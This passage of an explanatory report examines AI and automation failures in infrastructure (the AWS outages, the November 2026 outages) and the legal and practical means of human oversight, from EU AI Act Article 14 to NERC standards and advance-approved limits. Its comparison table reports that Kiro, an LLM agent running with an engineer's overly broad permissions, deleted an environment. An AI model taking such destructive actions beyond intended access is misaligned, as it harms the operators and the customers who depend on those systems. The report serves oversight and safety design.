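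Fortune (2026) also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial and Treadwell's announcement could both be accurate if the added friction consisted of automated checks, or applied to all changes regardless of who or what wrote them.

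Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one person's mistake spread too far.

That description is hard to accept in full, because a tool that presents the old wiki's information as a direct answer can remove clues that it is outdated. The engineer could also have been misled by reading the wiki directly, but might have noticed its date or an unfamiliar name. In this incident, a person received bad advice and acted on it, a situation that TenneT's user study of GridOptions left out. The failure happened even though the software only gave advice, but limits on how far a single change can spread would have reduced it.

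### Permissions, reversibility, speed and size

| | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What made the changes | Fixed DNS automation | Kiro, an LLM agent |
| Permissions | Those it needed for its normal job | An engineer's, broader than intended |
| Approval of each change | None, by design | Kiro's default request to its user; no second person |
| Harmful step | Deleting the plan in use | Deleting the environment, according to the Financial Times |
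| Time to restore | 2 hours 37 minutes for the DNS; over 14 hours in all | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| Effect | Most services in a major region | One cost-tracking tool in one region |

The fixed automation, though less sophisticated than the AI agent, did far more damage. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) lists Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit among the services affected by the October outage, and cites Reuters as calling it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. The outages differed in size because thousands of other programs stop working if DynamoDB's address record disappears, whereas few programs need Cost Explorer. A company assessing how dangerous an agent could be should therefore consider what relies on the systems the agent can change, as well as how capable the agent is.

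Narrower permissions could have prevented the December incident but would have helped little in October, because deleting old plans was part of the Enactors' job. The Enactors lacked a check to stop them from deleting a plan that was in use.

In both outages, deleting something was much quicker than restoring it. A common precaution is to mark an item as deleted but keep it for a while, so that people can restore it with one command. This works for plans, files and many databases, but it helps less with a running service, because customers notice as soon as the service stops.

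Whether an action is reversible can also change from one hour to the next. Software at AWS routinely shuts down servers that fail their health checks, which is normally harmless because replacements start within minutes. On the morning of October 20, health checks failed on the load balancers while new servers were still hard to start. The software shut servers down anyway, and Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, ran short of capacity. An agent with permission to take "reversible" actions would need to check that each action can be reversed at that moment.

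The two cases also differ in speed. A person can review one engineer's change to a production system, and some telecom operators require approval for critical changes. In October, nobody could have intervened between the clean-up and the empty record. Like a protective relay, the DNS automation depended on limits and tests set beforehand. Engineers then had to carry out the recovery by hand.

### The outages of November 2026

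A year later, a series of failures within one week led to widespread speculation about AI. The table combines details from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Organization | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 11–12 | Email down for nearly a day | Two bugs in network software, one of them undetected for three months |
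| Federal Aviation Administration, November 13 | Longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years; over 12,000 cancellations | A router problem in Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | Delayed payments | A software bug |
| United Airlines, November 16 | Pilots' apps down for 30 minutes | A technical problem |
| Apple, November 17 | App Store and other services disrupted | An internal update |
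| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | Classified internal network down | Maintenance, including security patches |

The US government and the companies said that no evidence linked the outages to each other or to a cyberattack. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system around the same time, in a separate incident. Microsoft said that AI or agents did not cause its outage, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned controller was involved. Microsoft's outage more closely resembles AWS's in October 2025, since both began with a previously unnoticed fault in conventional software.

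AI may have contributed indirectly. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws, and organizations are rushing to fix them before attackers use them. A team with less time to test a patch is more likely to break something. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems at the NSA failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

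Clayton also suggested that a large increase in patching explained the other outages, but the evidence for this is thin. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine incidents from that week and found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA. Microsoft's older bug came from a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer, but Microsoft has not said whether the fix was for security.

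Other explanations don't depend on an increase in patching. Whittaker (2026) blames decades of underinvestment in old systems in *Outages keep piling up*. The research chief of Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *'The whole internet screams at once'*). Downdetector received 6.4 million reports from the US that week. To test the patching explanation, investigators would need to know which updates each organization had installed shortly before its outage, and how much testing it had skipped to install them sooner.

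## Legal and regulatory requirements for human control

A phone company that requires human approval for critical changes can define "critical" itself and drop the requirement at any time. Legal and regulatory requirements are harder to drop, but few yet cover learned controllers. The European Union's are the most detailed, but they will not apply to infrastructure until December 2027. In North America, the binding grid rules mainly concern control room staff.

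### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. An AI system that runs part of a power grid is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

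The European Commission's draft guidelines from earlier in 2026 narrow the category further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and unregulated at another. Companies do not have to tell suppliers they have been designated, but they can require compliance in the purchase contract.

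The consultation on the draft closed in June, before lawmakers adopted the new definition. The draft's test is whether a system protects something directly. Under the amended law, the consequences of the system's failure also matter, so some of the Commission's examples may have to change.

The Act does not cover ordinary automation, because software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI. It would not have covered the DNS programs behind Amazon's 14-hour outage.

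### Three systems under the definition

A cooling optimizer like Google's is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to save energy. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the European Commission, lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing center as high-risk but network optimization as not high-risk. Google's local controls also check every instruction the optimizer sends, and hand-written rules can take over, so a failure of the optimizer alone should not endanger anyone. Without those safeguards, the optimizer could count as high-risk, which gives operators a reason to keep them.

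The rules are less clear about damage to property. The definition covers failures that endanger property, but the exception that brings optimizers back into scope mentions only health and safety. If overheating ruined a hall of servers but hurt nobody, a lawyer could argue that the optimizer was covered or that it wasn't.

**A grid advice tool** like TenneT's GridOptions is the least certain case of the three. It may not count as AI, since its first version contains no trained model. However, a new annex to the Act lists systems "based on search and optimisation" among the types of AI, and that describes GridOptions well.

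If a grid tool counts as AI, the Commission's examples classify it as high-risk in some uses but not others. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the decision. A tool that warns the control center of coming outages is also not high-risk, because the Commission reasons that a false warning does not cause an outage.

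That reasoning overlooks the more dangerous error, a missing warning. In 2003, operators in Ohio lost their alarms for over an hour and did not know it. The Commission also relies on the tool being one precaution among several and not essential. This may be true when a company installs it, but it may become less true as operators lose the habit of looking for problems themselves.

A radio energy-saving agent resembles the network optimization that the Commission exempts. But it also resembles a traffic-light controller that the Commission counts as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances. An agent that switches off the wrong cell could block an emergency call. Under the amended law, the test is whether such a failure "would endanger health and safety", which may depend on whether neighboring cells can carry the call. An arbiter designed to protect emergency services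 from such agents would be more likely to qualify as a safety component than the agents it restrains.

### Article 14 and the duty to keep logs

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behavior;
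- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it does;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit a high-risk AI system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve each action. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A technician who is not allowed to press the stop button would not meet this requirement.

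Two of the requirements are difficult to meet in infrastructure. Awareness of over-reliance is a state of mind, and an on-screen warning may satisfy an inspector without changing how operators behave. The stop button must bring the system to a safe state, but a power grid may have no safe state during a disturbance.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The 2026 amendments left these duties and Article 14 unchanged.

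### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | General provisions, including a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| July 27, 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including infrastructure |
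| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

No operator has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty on staff knowledge already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, though the amendments weakened it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

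Systems already in use by December 2, 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. It is unclear how this would work for a controller like BCOOLER, whose developers retrained its networks every day, because its behavior may have changed even though its design did not.

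### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

The guidance that CISA issued with Australian and other partner agencies in December 2025 covers all three of these systems if they control physical equipment, whether or not the EU would call them high-risk. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and how to handle data, vendors and integration.
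3. Set up governance, with testing and clear responsibility.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safe practices.

The agencies keep people responsible for safety. They want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, so a plant needs another way to run and a plan for switching to it. They also want staff to keep the skills they need to work without the software.

The guidance is more practical than Article 14 in one respect. The Act requires a way to stop the AI, while the guidance also covers what the plant and its staff do next. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator breaks no law by ignoring it, although a regulator, insurer or court could later ask why.

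### Certified operators on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. It has also published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which discusses these tools mainly as support for human operators.

Several existing standards already matter, although they do not mention machine learning:

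- **PER-003** requires grid operators to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate.
- **PER-005** requires companies to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train operators for them, and verify at least once that each person can perform the tasks assigned to them. If a task changes, the company has six months to verify this again. Companies responsible for the most critical operating limits must also provide emergency training on simulators.
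- **TOP-010** requires a separate monitor that tells operators when their alarm software has failed. In 2003, such a monitor could have told the operators in Ohio that their alarms were out.

A learned controller would not remove the need for a certified operator. But verifying a skill once does not show whether the operator still has it after several years of using an advice tool. The six-month rule in PER-005 could help if a company decided that installing the tool had changed the task, and then tested operators without the tool. PER-005 does not clearly require the company to do either.

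The alarm rule is a better model for supervising learned controllers. It specifies a failure that people must be able to see, and it applies whether the alarm software uses hand-written rules or a neural network. A similar rule could require a warning when a controller has stopped receiving new data or when its shield is blocking an unusual number of actions.

### New York's audit

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports the regulators' concern that increasing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The order, which Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes in more detail, gave utilities 60 days, or until mid-November, to file:

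- a complete inventory of every use of AI in their operations;
- their policies, procedures and protocols for it.

The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", where a system may fail when conditions change. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the country.

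The New York order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition includes grid advice tools and forecasting programs, which may fall outside the EU's high-risk category. Read literally, it could include a thermostat. The order thus covers far more software than the EU rules do, but imposes much lighter requirements. As reported, it requires disclosure but not a stop button, human approval or a fallback controller.

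Most of the uses reported so far also do not involve direct control. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modeling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it also uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The inventories are valuable mainly because a regulator cannot supervise a controller it does not know about. They would give regulators a better measure of dependency if they also recorded how long each utility could operate without the software and when its staff last tried to do so.

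### Reconstructing what an AI system did

An inventory shows which systems a utility has, but not what they did at a given time. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. "Most" is one person's judgment, not a survey finding. Wilden also reports that output that utilities cannot audit is holding back wider use of AI.

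Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law has become better at settling who is responsible for a decision, but that the responsible organization often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. The article's examples are hiring and credit, but a grid company that rents a model could have the same problem if the vendor keeps the inputs and changes the model without notice.

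To reconstruct one action by a cooling controller, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the model version, the limits in force, the proposed action, the result of each check and the command the equipment received. The model version is needed because daily retraining would produce about 90 versions in a three-month trial. These records would take little storage, since BCOOLER's 50 readings and 12 settings, saved every five minutes, come to about 18,000 numbers a day.

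Recording why a controller took an action is harder than recording what it did. For BCOOLER, the record could show that the chosen action had the lowest predicted energy use of those within the limits. For a network that outputs an action directly, the record might show only that these inputs produced this output. An investigator could still change one reading and rerun the model to see whether the action changes, but only if the utility has kept the model as well as the log.

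### Oversight of a loop faster than a person

Some controllers act many times before a person could judge even one action. If the controller acts every $\tau$ seconds, the number of actions it takes before someone stops it is roughly

$$N=\frac{t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{judge}}+t_{\text{stop}}}{\tau}$$

Suppose the three times add up to two minutes, which is optimistic for an unfamiliar fault:

| Controller | Time between actions | Actions before the stop |
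|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | 5 minutes | At most 1 |
| Radio app that recalculates every 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 12 |
| Fastest kind of radio app | 10 milliseconds | 12,000 |

A person can supervise a data center's cooling plant as it runs. The fastest applications controlling a radio network act too quickly for this, so a stop button only limits how long a fault lasts. People can instead approve limits and conditions in advance and have software enforce them on every action.

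#### The case for approving limits in advance

Engineers already set the limits for protective relays in advance, when they have time to study them, run simulations and consult colleagues. The relays then enforce those limits automatically and equally strictly every time, and nobody proposes that a person should approve each trip.

Limits on how fast a controller can change a setting can also give people time to intervene. Suppose that cooling water is at 6 °C and may not exceed 7 °C, and that the controller may raise it by at most 0.1 °C every five minutes. A faulty controller would then need 50 minutes to reach 7 °C, which gives an operator time to catch the problem. The rate limit may not help if something other than the controller is warming the water.

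Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read as allowing oversight without human judgment on every action, since it requires measures that suit the system's autonomy and context. Requiring human judgment on every action would rule out fast control entirely, including automatic protection that makes the grid safer.

#### The case against

Advance approval covers only what someone anticipated, and BCOOLER's developers had no reliable way to find missing constraints. Limits on individual controllers can also fail to prevent harm that several controllers cause together, as with the two radio cells.

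Conditions also change after the approval. One of Amazon's DNS programs checked that its plan was current, but was then delayed and applied the plan after it had become obsolete. An engineer who approves a temperature range in March may have left the company by the time a new type of server makes that range unsafe.

Approving a system's limits in advance may also not meet the legal requirement, because Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use. If advance approval were enough, a company could approve very wide limits once, assign someone to watch a screen, and call the result human oversight.

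#### When advance approval could be enough

The objections are strongest against approval that nobody revisits. Advance approval could reasonably meet the duty if an independent check enforces the limits, the approval expires or lapses when conditions leave the studied range, and someone with the authority to tighten the limits regularly reviews the records. This reviewer supervises the controller's pattern of behavior instead of its individual actions. The system also needs a safe state it can reach without human help, because a person will arrive too late to choose one.

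A cooling plant can meet all of these conditions. A radio network can meet them for limits on commands, such as never switching off the last cell that covers a street, but less easily for limits on effects that depend on other agents. The lack of a safe state is a serious obstacle for a learned controller that switches transmission lines. Advance approval of such a controller would be easier to defend if it covered only a short list of actions that engineers had studied individually.

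A learned protective relay would be the hardest case under the Act. It would clearly be a safety component, since its whole purpose would be to prevent damage, and it would act within milliseconds. Switching it off would leave the line unprotected, so a stop button could bring the system to a safe state only if a conventional relay were running alongside it.
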